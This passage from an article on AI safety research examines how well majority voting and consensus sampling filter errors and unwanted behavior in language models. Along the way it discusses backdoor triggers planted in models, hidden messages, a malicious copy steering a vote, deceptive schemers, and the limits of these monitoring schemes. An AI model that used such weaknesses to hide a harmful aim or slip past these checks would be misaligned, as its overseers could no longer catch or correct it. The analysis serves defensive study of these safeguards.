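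The hidden rate better explains why the mixtures didn't help. Rewording a prompt changes θ, and the result of a large yes-or-no vote over several wordings depends on the average of their rates. Mixing wordings can therefore correct a wrong answer only if the other wordings move this average across one half. Nitarach's alternative instructions did slightly worse than the standard prompt when used alone (36 to 39 problems), so there was little reason to expect them to move the average in the right direction.

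### Correlation in real sampling logs

Bay and Yearick measured correlation both between problems and within a problem. To measure it between problems, they used public logs in which two Llama 3 models from 2024 each answered problems from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, up to 10,000 times.

| Problems | Model | Right in a single sample | ρ between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 77% | 0.47 |
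| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B | 93% | 0.41 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B | 27% | 0.48 |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B | 48% | 0.61 |

With correlations this high, 10,000 answers to one problem give about as precise an estimate of a model's average accuracy as two answers to two different problems. The larger model has the lower correlation on GSM8K but the higher one on MATH, so these four results don't show a simple relationship between capability and correlation.

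The estimate of correlation within a problem comes from a different log, in which the small model Llama-3.2-1B answered each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 256 times in each of five separate sessions. If something other than the prompt and the weights made a whole session go well or badly, the model's success rate on a given problem would vary between sessions by more than chance. It varied hardly more than that, and the correlation from this source was about 0.0007, compared with 0.40 between problems in the same log.

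This supports treating samples for one prompt as independent, as the mathematics of voting requires. It also means that nearly all the correlation comes from differences between prompts, which a vote over samples from one prompt can't average out.

A plurality vote can miss many problems that a model sometimes solves. In the same log, a single sample was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 samples was right for 88% of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45%. It was already close to that level after 64 samples.

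A strict majority vote would have done much worse, because the right answer had more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the plurality vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, where the wrong answers were so scattered that the right one was still the most common. The correlation ρ doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on whether each sample was right, not on whether the wrong samples agreed. Experiments would have to measure separately how much wrong answers concentrate when a model reasons.

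These models are small or old, and current ones solve most of these problems in a single attempt, so the exact figures are of limited use today. The figures also concern mathematical errors, and unwanted behavior may be spread over prompts quite differently. Finding out requires measuring its rate on each prompt directly, which takes a different plan from measuring the average. Two samples per prompt may be enough for the average, but they can't distinguish a prompt with a rate of 40% from one with a rate of 60%, and the outcome of a vote depends on that difference.

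### Panels of different models

Votes from different models, unlike repeated samples from one model, don't share weights, but they still share a prompt. The models may also have been trained on similar data, in which case they will tend to get the same questions wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which reduces the nine votes to about two effective ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would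 have been less than one.

To test whether the shortfall arises because some questions are hard for everyone, Kohli grouped the questions by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. The models mostly err together on questions that people agree on.

Kohli's measurements help to distinguish estimation from voting, which the paper's title blurs together. On three sets of questions, the effective number of votes was almost constant, at 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5, but the shortfall against independent voting was 22, 14 and 8 percentage points. The models were more accurate on the sets with smaller shortfalls, and the effective number does not account for accuracy.

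Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, found an even stronger correlation when Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily advice on large American stocks. In calm markets, when all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters. The correlation between pairs doesn't determine the accuracy of a three-way majority, so Zhang calculates the loss in accuracy under an explicit assumption about how the hidden rates are distributed.

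In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, so a few correct votes are seldom enough to outvote them.

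## Voting on open-ended answers and actions

On a multiple-choice question, two samples that both pick option C count as the same vote. But most unwanted behavior appears in free text or in actions, where two samples rarely match exactly. A model that refuses a dangerous request ten times may word each refusal differently. Someone has to decide which responses count as the same vote before counting them, and that decision can reverse the result.

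### One behavior in several forms

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant whether a charger is safe for an old laptop, and it isn't. In 28% of samples, the assistant says it is safe. In the rest, it gives one of four acceptable replies, each in 18% of all samples: it says no, recommends another charger, asks for the laptop's model number, or refers the customer to a technician. To keep the example simple, each type of reply always has the same wording.

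Exact matching treats these as five separate answers. The bad one is the most common, so a plurality vote becomes more likely to pick it as the number of samples grows. If someone first sorts the responses into acceptable and bad, the acceptable ones win by 72 to 28. The table shows how often the bad answer wins, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Exact matching | Sorted into acceptable and bad |
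|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% |
| 11 | 41% | 6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% |

A strict majority rule with exact matching would eventually return nothing at all, since no form has more than half of the probability.

The sorting doesn't have to be complete, because merging any two of the acceptable forms gives them 36% together, enough to beat 28%. But a wrong merger can do more harm than no merger. If a method groups "it is safe" with the request for a model number, perhaps because both mention the laptop, that group has 46% and beats each of the other forms. A response drawn at random from the winning group is then bad 61% of the time.

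Accurate sorting can also hurt. In the earlier example of the exaggerated sales figure, exact matching returns the true figure, but sorting the responses into honest and exaggerated makes exaggeration win with 60% of the vote. With only two groups, the threshold of one half applies again.

### Grouping by meaning

Exact matching can reject correct answers even when they are short. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran AI agents on factual questions and found that the scoring program had rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul".

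Computer programs are easier to group than prose, because developers can run them. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) describes earlier work that ran each sampled program on the same inputs, grouped the programs by their outputs and returned one from the largest group. If the available inputs don't separate the programs well enough, developers can generate more inputs. A program that does harm only on an input nobody tries will still share a group with harmless programs.

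*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups prose answers that have the same meaning and adds up their probabilities. It does this to measure how unsure a model is, but a vote can use the same groups. Two responses usually count as having the same meaning if each implies the other. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), for example, groups two responses if a small language model trained to judge implication gives a probability above 0.5 in both directions.

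This test can be too strict. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) points out that two correct descriptions of what happens when ice is heated can fail it just because they present the information in a different order. Two correct answers can also fail if one includes a correct detail that the other leaves out. Splitting good answers this way recreates the charger problem, especially if the bad answer is short and always worded the same way.

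A looser approach uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. *EvidenceRL* (2026) uses them to vote on medical diagnoses. It draws ten responses per patient, takes five diagnoses from each, and goes through the names from most to least frequent. Each name joins the first group whose average embedding has a similarity of at least 0.85 to its own, or starts a new group if there is none. Diagnoses that appear in more of the ten responses then rank higher.

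Choosing a figure other than 0.85 could change the winner. The groups can also depend on the order in which a program considers the responses, because A can be similar to B, and B to C, while A and C are far apart. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several automatic methods with a human annotator's grouping and found that the methods agreed with the annotator on roughly 80–90% of pairs of responses. That may be good enough for estimating uncertainty, but a safety filter could fail if many of the remaining pairs contain one harmful response and one harmless one.

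Other methods look for the densest region of embeddings instead of counting matches. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports accuracy within three percentage points of exact-match voting on short-answer tests, with a method that also works on long answers. *Semantic Voting* (2025), which selects responses for a model's further training, discards everything outside the largest group before it scores the rest, because unusual responses can distort the scores. That removes a rare bad response, and it removes a rare good one just as readily. (In such training, whatever program extracts or groups the answers also decides what the model learns from.)

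A language model can also do the grouping. Universal self-consistency shows a model all the responses and asks which is most consistent with the others. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) suggests treating two answers as equivalent if a model gives them the same score. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the defense closest to the sorting in the charger example. The model labels each of its own responses safe or harmful, the majority label wins, and a tie leads to a refusal.

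If the labels were perfect, however, voting would be unnecessary, because one could return any response labeled acceptable. With five samples in the charger example, at least one is acceptable 99.8% of the time, but the acceptable group wins the vote only 86% of the time. Voting is useful when a method can tell which responses are alike but can't reliably tell which are good, or when its labels are noisy.

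A model that labels its own responses may repeat the mistakes it made when writing them. If the consistent assistant from the code review example labeled its own bad approvals, it would probably rely on the senior engineer's comment again and call them safe, and the vote would be unanimous.

### Voting sentence by sentence

A long response can mix good and bad claims, so a single vote on the whole may be too coarse. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, vote on one sentence at a time. Their method samples five versions of the next sentence. For each word in a version, it counts how many of the five contain that word, then averages these counts to score the version. It adds the highest-scoring version to the response, and the model continues from there.

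They tested the method on summaries of news articles. On one set of articles, human judges found no error in 74.7% of the sentences that Llama 2, a model from 2023, wrote with this method, compared with 69.0% for beam search, a standard technique that tracks several likely continuations at once. On a second set the two were practically equal, at 74.1% and 73.9%. The share of sentences that the article didn't support fell from 8.5% to 4.6% on the first set and from 7.7% to 6.1% on the second.

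Most of the Llama 2 summaries also began with "Sure!", which the judges had instructions to mark as meaningless. Voting did not remove this opening because the model used it nearly every time. A stray invention usually appears in only one sample out of five, so it is voted out.

Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning when one word matters a great deal. Suppose a vote scores each sample by how many samples contain each of its words, on average, and picks the highest score. Four samples read "You should not mix these drugs" and one reads "You should mix these drugs". Every word of the dangerous sentence appears in all five samples, so it scores 5. The safe sentence scores about 4.8 because "not" appears in only four, so the vote picks the dangerous sample over the four safe ones.

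### Voting on actions

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by running commands on a computer. Its actions often look different but do the same thing. In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) give the example of "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl", two commands that list the same files in the same order. When they sampled five commands for each task and compared them by exact match, no command had a majority 86% of the time. Voting over ten samples raised the success rate of CodeLlama-34B, an older open model, from 27.1% to only 28.7%, well within the variation between runs.

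Instead of counting votes, Soft Self-Consistency scores each sampled action by the probability the model gave its tokens and picks the action with the highest score. In a simulated online shop, its success rate was 24.6%, compared with 18.0% for voting and 16.0% for greedy decoding.

Such a rule can be a worse safety filter than no vote. One score they considered is the probability of the exact wording, found by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens. In the charger example, the bad answer scores 28% and each acceptable answer scores 18%. The rule would therefore return the bad answer whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 81% of the time with five samples.

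Agents can also vote on each other's proposals. In one procedure from *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), each of three agents writes a solution, sees all three in a numbered list and replies with the number of the best one. No two solutions have to match, because an agent can vote for a solution that differs from its own. The result therefore depends on how well the agents judge the solutions. The agents also have to vote before acting, because many actions can't be undone.

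### Reliability amplification

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out a scheme of this kind in 2016, before large language models existed. He was planning to build strong agents out of many weaker ones, and such teams can be less reliable than their members. If each of ten agents fails 1% of the time and any single failure spoils the result, the team fails almost 10% of the time. If those teams are combined into larger teams, failure soon becomes nearly certain. Christiano therefore wanted a procedure that turns an agent that usually works into a similarly capable one that fails much less often. He called this problem reliability amplification.

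In his simplest model, each copy of the agent follows a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a benign policy has to behave well on every input. For a single decision, the procedure is:

1. Draw three copies independently.
2. Let them talk for a while, and have each propose an action.
3. Let each copy approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
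4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three copies are good, they produce a good action. Two or more bad copies make the procedure fail, but the probability of this is only about 3ε². The important case is a single bad copy, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the good copies can't tell good proposals from bad and the choice is random, the bad proposal wins a third of the time, so the failure rate is still about ε.

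Let r be the probability that the bad proposal wins against two good copies. The overall failure rate is roughly 3rε + 3ε². For ε = 1%, it is about 1% if r is one third, about 0.3% if r is one tenth, and 0.03% if the good copies always win. The last figure is the same as for a three-sample vote on a yes-or-no question.

Christiano described a fall in the failure rate from ε to the order of ε² as basically the best case. He thought it more likely that the good copies would recognize each other imperfectly and the rate would fall by some constant factor, which he hoped would be large. Repeating the procedure could then multiply the gains. The copies' judgment has to meet a condition much like the one in Condorcet's theorem. According to *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), researchers extended that theorem to approval voting in 2010 by assuming that voters are more likely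 to approve the correct option than any incorrect one.

Majority voting requires that good copies can agree. Ordinary fault-tolerant computers run a calculation three times and take the majority result, which works because a calculation has one right answer. In Christiano's counterexample, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognize one another's answers as good, the bad answer looks no different from the rest, and no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%. If copies could tell good answers from bad, three votes would reduce it to about 0.03%.

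The copies also need roughly equal abilities. Christiano imagined an agent that is usually a friendly human but occasionally a malicious superintelligence. If two of the humans held a discussion with the superintelligence, it would probably have far more influence than its one vote. Even if it couldn't get its own proposal accepted, it could tip the choice between the humans' proposals toward one with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. If each copy has a small probability ε of being malicious, the chance that at least one of three is malicious is about 3ε, so the procedure could fail more often than a single copy when the malicious copy is much more capable than the others.

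When decisions follow one another, the copies also need a shared plan that any of them could carry on, or at least one shared by each pair, with the third copy able to arbitrate. Without one, three good copies may propose different first steps because each has a different plan. Only the copy that proposed the winning step then knows how to continue, and if that copy turns out to be bad, the other two can't take over. Malon and Zhu's experiment shows a mild form of this dependence. An automatic score for factual accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.62 when the model continued from each winning sentence, but only to 0.51 when they voted on sentences from complete responses.

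Discussion and voting also take time that the copies could have spent on the task itself, so the procedure costs some ability. Christiano wanted to alternate it with the step that builds stronger agents. Suppose that reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while the other step multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. For every round of reliability amplification, one can afford log R / log R′ rounds of the other step without failing more often. Capability grows overall if

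Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

He considered this condition quite plausible but far from certain.

### Inputs on which the agent usually fails

A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that it seems to need a small probability of failure on every input, because if the agent is very likely to fail on some questions, voting makes it fail on them even more often. The reader also wondered how a failure could be independent of the input, since a bad response presumably has a cause and the input is the most obvious place to look for it.

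Christiano's definition leaves such questions out, since it counts a policy as benign only if it behaves well on all inputs. He assumed that the rate is ε for every prompt, as it is for the erratic code reviewer. The consistent reviewer has a different problem, which Christiano called security amplification. This means making it harder to find inputs on which the agent is unacceptably likely to fail.

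He preferred to measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than by the share of inputs that are bad. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so a single bad input among billions matters if it is easy to find. A bad input that is exponentially hard to find is unlikely to come up in practice.

One of Christiano's examples is an agent that fails whenever it reads a certain magic phrase. All three copies would read the phrase and fail together. His proposed remedy, meta-execution, breaks the input into small pieces and gives each to a separate copy. The copies then work out the meaning together without any of them seeing the whole phrase. An attacker would have to induce the copies to produce the phrase themselves. Christiano later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own.

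He also suggested asking the agent about many random variants of an input, which is closer to an ordinary vote. This would help with the consistent assistant if most variants left out the comment about the senior engineer, but not if they only reworded the comment and the assistant still trusted it. Whoever designs the variants therefore needs some idea of which details shouldn't matter.

### Abstaining when agreement is low

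Another option is to answer only when the samples agree. Mehta tested this on four models acting as agents, with ten runs for each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. A majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps, such as opening the wrong document, that commit the agent to a wrong answer. When the agents answered only if all three runs agreed, three of the four models were right on 87–88% of the questions they answered, 6–14 points more than with a single run.

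When models abstained unless their three runs agreed, three of the four answered only 54–62% of the questions, and those were probably easier than the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers fell from 18.5% of all questions to about 7.5%, but its correct answers also fell, from 81.5% to about 54%. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, hardly benefited, since it was right only 73% of the time even when its three runs agreed. Abstention removes errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that a model makes every time.

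Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine abstention with several different models. Their method needs no grouping, because it compares the probabilities that the models give to the same text. The user assumes that at least s of the k models are safe, without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of attempts, R. In each attempt, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws a response y, and returns it with probability

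(average of the s smallest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y).

If only one of the three models would ever write y, the two smallest probabilities are close to zero and the algorithm almost never accepts y. After R rejections, it abstains.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even for harm that no inspection of the text could reveal, such as a hidden message. To defeat this guarantee with a secret trigger for bad behavior, an attacker would have to plant the trigger in more than k − s of the k models. The method offers less protection against prompts that break the safety training of many models at once, because fewer than s models may then remain safe.

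The algorithm limits risk by sometimes abstaining, and how often it abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. This overlap is the sum, over all possible responses, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives to that response. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 44 attempts, and the bound on risk is then 44 times the safe models' average risk. For long texts, the overlap can be far smaller than 0.2, since two models that would give the same advice may share almost no exact wordings.

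In simulations for *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), consensus sampling abstained in 72–83% of cases. The paper proposes a variant that never abstains and instead returns one of the rejected responses after the last rejection. With safe models in the majority and no collusion among the unsafe ones, the variant returned a safe model's response in 83% of cases and an unsafe model's in 17%. The original returned a safe model's response in 20% of cases and an unsafe model's in about 8%, and abstained in the rest.

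Neither version can filter the dispositions of a single model. If all k models are identical, each response has the same probability under all of them, so the two averages in the formula are equal and the algorithm returns the first sample it draws.

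## Experiments with repeated sampling on questions that have known answers

To measure how many of a model's errors a majority vote can remove, researchers can draw dozens of samples for each test question and compare the most common answer with the known correct one.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how highly capable AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal at all. To measure the difference, they used a standard identity from statistics:

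error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer to a question and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of single answers around that average. Statisticians usually average over many retrained copies of a model, but Hägele and colleagues averaged over samples from one trained model, generally at least 30 per question. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average.

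One version of the bias-variance identity matches voting closely. Under right-or-wrong scoring, bias is 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and variance is the probability that a sample differs from the modal answer. A plurality vote over a very large number of samples removes the variance but not the bias.

Removing variance doesn't always reduce error. Suppose a model gets one yes-or-no question wrong in 10% of samples and another in 60%. On the first question, the bias is 0, all of the error is variance, and a large vote eliminates it. On the second, the bias is 1 and the variance is 0.4, but the variance lowers the error because the 40% of samples that differ from the most common answer are correct. A large vote removes them and raises the error from 60% to 100%.

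Because variance can have either sign in this version, Hägele and colleagues calculated error-incoherence from versions that score probabilities, mainly with cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. Squared error gave similar results. For yes-or-no answers scored by squared error, error-incoherence has a simple relation to the average error rate s and the error correlation ρ. On a question with error rate θ, the error is proportional to θ and the squared bias to θ², so the share of variance over all questions is 1 − E[θ²]/s. Since E[θ²] = s² + ρs(1 − s), this equals

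(1 − s)(1 − ρ).

The erratic code reviewer therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and the consistent one has an error-incoherence of 0. Between these extremes, the measure doesn't determine the effect of voting. The two sets of prompts compared earlier, each with an average rate of 10% and a correlation of one third, both have an error-incoherence of 0.6, yet voting over unlimited samples eliminates the behavior in one set and leaves a failure rate of 3.6% in the other.

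### Averaging groups of samples

Hägele and colleagues also tested directly whether combining samples reduces variance. They ran o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They drew 320 samples for every question, formed ten groups of each size up to 32 without reusing a sample, and compared the groups' combined answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change.

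o4-mini was prompted to state how likely each of the four options was to be correct, for example 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and a group's answer was the mean of these lists rather than the option with the most votes. For squared error, the result follows from algebra, because the mean of E independent draws has the same expected value as one draw and 1/E of its variance. The experiment is a useful check that the samples behave as independent, but a different result was very unlikely.

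A vote also turns a lead of any size into a win. The table gives the squared error on a two-option question when each sample names one of the options.

| Share of samples with the right answer | One sample | Average of very many | Vote over very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 2.00 |

Averaging helps in both rows because squared error is lower for a hedged answer than for a confident wrong one. Voting takes both error and bias to zero in the first row, where the right answer leads, and to their maximum in the second, where a wrong answer leads. Acting on the average still requires picking an option, and when each sample names a single option, picking the one with the highest average is the same as a plurality vote.

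Hägele and colleagues add that combining several attempts, which they call ensembling, is impractical for agents acting in the world, because an agent usually can't reset the world and try again. Voting on each action before taking it, as in Christiano's scheme, avoids the need for a reset. Hägele and colleagues also expect variance to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it.

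### The dispute over the wider conclusion

The main finding of *The Hot Mess of AI* is that variance made up a larger share of models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on tests that included science questions and programming tasks. It also held within single questions, when Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of the samples with the shorter half. The effect of model size was less clear. In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of error on easy questions and a somewhat larger share on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

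From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post about the paper, they wrote that incoherence increasingly dominates failures as tasks get harder. If so, voting looks promising as a filter, at least where a system can vote before it acts.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of a model's error due to incoherence doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely "incoherent" by this measure, but it hardly ever fails, and we can't infer from the measure whether it can pursue a goal. RobertM also calls the results on model size mixed at best and says the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, which are models that hide an unwanted aim. Finally,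 RobertM distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias that reflects a propensity. A small model may fail in the same way every time because the task is too hard for it.

One co-author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, replied that parts of the blog post were sloppy and that the team had revised it, but he defended the paper. He argued that the model in RobertM's example would be much less worrying than one with a large bias, because its unwanted behavior would be unlikely to stay consistent across instances or over time. He also said the paper does not exclude schemers, since a schemer reliably produces an outcome that nobody wanted and its failures therefore count as bias. He conceded that the relation between intelligence and incoherence is complex, but called the relation between task length and incoherence extremely robust.

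In another reply to RobertM's post, a member of the team suggested the more exact name "cross-sample error-consistency" and distinguished it from consistency within one transcript. A vote depends on consistency across samples, so a response that competently carries out a bad plan from beginning to end can still lose if most other samples don't follow the same plan.

Even the result on task length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available options than a short one. Answers from longer samples would then scatter more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The cause of the scatter matters less for voting than for predictions about future systems, because voting removes scatter from any cause. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure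 modes* accepts the result but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies.

### When wrong answers coincide

Among many possible answers, the right one can win a plurality vote with a minority of the samples if the wrong ones scatter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how much they scatter and whether reasoning changes it. The measure, called the collision index, is the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem, picked at random, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

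C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose five samples are wrong, three with the answer 12, one with 15 and one with 20. The index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. It would be 0 if all five answers differed and 1 if all five were the same.

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training as well as in their use of reasoning, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Althoubi avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, using the same weights. The full experiment drew eight samples per problem from each of eight model settings, for a total of 74,944 samples across 1,171 problems. Half of the samples came from the two Qwen3 models, and the table gives those models' average collision index.

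| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (easier contest problems) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is their consistent direction. The comparisons are not fully independent, however, because they involve only two sets of weights. On the open-ended mathematics problems, the models also produced about half as many distinct answers with reasoning as without.

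A model that reasons gets fewer problems wrong, and those it still gets wrong may be ones where a particular wrong answer is especially likely. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without. Nine comparisons had enough such problems, and reasoning raised the index in all nine, by about as much as before.

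The distribution of their wrong answers should make voting work less well on reasoning models, but only on problems that they don't mostly get right. Althoubi uses "danger zone" for the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples are correct. Reasoning reduced this share from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, and it shrank in all ten comparisons.

The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, an eight-sample vote removed 25.0% of the single-sample errors for the four settings with reasoning and 24.9% for the four without. On problems where a minority of samples had the right answer, the vote found it 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. A lower rate would be expected if reasoning models' errors are more concentrated, but these models left so few such problems that the difference could be chance. When most samples were right, the vote almost never returned a wrong answer.

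Althoubi also tried giving more weight to samples that looked more reliable, such as those whose answers the model gave a higher probability. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test significantly improved on a plain count. The weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

A high collision index could arise because each question has its own tempting wrong answer, or because samples from the same session share errors for another reason. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, distinguished between these explanations by drawing several batches of samples for each question. For each batch, they used the other batches to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated independent samples with those probabilities and checked whether these agreed on wrong answers as strongly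 as the real samples did.

For five open models, each tested on GPQA Diamond and AIME problems, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. But the GPT-4.1 samples came from 53 participants in a university course who each wrote their own prompts, so the probabilities may have varied between batches. Allowing for this variation more than explained the missing agreement on AIME. The results for the open models support the idea that each prompt has a hidden rate, and that samples agree on a wrong answer because the model tends to give that answer to that question.

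### Questions of mixed difficulty

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, asked GPT-3.5 the same multiple-choice questions many times and found that accuracy on several tests first rose and then fell as they added samples. They called a question easy if a majority vote over unlimited samples would get it right and hard if it wouldn't. On a set of school physics questions, accuracy kept rising on the easy ones and falling on the hard ones.

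For yes-or-no questions, one can calculate when the total turns around. If one sample is right with probability p, going from 2m − 1 to 2m + 1 samples changes the accuracy of the vote by

C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ × (2p − 1).

The last factor is positive on easy questions and negative on hard ones. The middle factor shrinks as m grows, and it shrinks most slowly when p is near one half. Suppose a share α of the questions is easy, with probability p₁ of a right answer, and the rest are hard, with probability p₂. Accuracy rises at first if the gains on easy questions outweigh the losses on hard ones at m = 1. It falls later if p₂ is closer to one half than p₁, because the losses then fade more slowly than the gains. Chen and colleagues put the best number of samples at about

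K* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

In the earlier example of a behavior with a rate of 10% on four fifths of prompts and 55% on the rest, α is 0.8, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.45. The formula gives 6.9, so seven samples are best, with a failure rate of 12.4%. (The theorem that Chen and colleagues printed alongside this formula reverses the condition on α. It would predict a steady rise here, although accuracy starts at 81% and ends at 80%.)

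Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models without reasoning training.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

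Voting lowers accuracy on many questions, mostly by a small amount, and raises it by larger amounts on fewer questions. If the right answer appears in 15% of samples and a wrong one leads clearly, a large vote lowers accuracy on that question by 15 percentage points. If the right answer leads with 40%, the vote raises accuracy by up to 60 points. A filter on unwanted behavior could show the reverse pattern, with small improvements on many prompts and a large deterioration on a few.

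Bahuguna tried to identify the questions on which voting reduces accuracy without looking at the correct answers. One rule was to draw eight samples, accept the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise use the full vote. This used fewer samples but did not improve accuracy. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness for these models. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama-3-8B's only 28.6%.

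The probability of the final letter didn't help to choose between samples for the same question either. When a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the leading answer, the model typically still gave the letter it wrote odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option. The variation between samples therefore arises in the chain of reasoning, which almost always determines the final letter.

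### Trying different prompts

If a model prefers a wrong answer because of how it approaches a question, different instructions might lead it to a different answer. As described earlier, Nitarach tried mixing instructions in AIMO 3, a 2026 mathematics contest for AI systems, and found no improvement at temperature 1. Random sampling at that temperature might already have supplied enough variety, so Nitarach also tried an equal mixture of four prompts at temperature 0.5, where the samples vary less. With the mixture, the model solved 36 of the 50 problems, compared with 38 with the standard prompt at the same temperature.

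Each of those figures comes from a single run. Scores with the standard setup ranged from 34 to 42 over 21 runs, so a difference of two problems is weak evidence. A single run can also be misleading. With a prompt that told it to start by writing code, the model solved 41 problems the first time, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated the run. The experiments rule out a large benefit from these prompts, but they could have missed a benefit of one or two problems.

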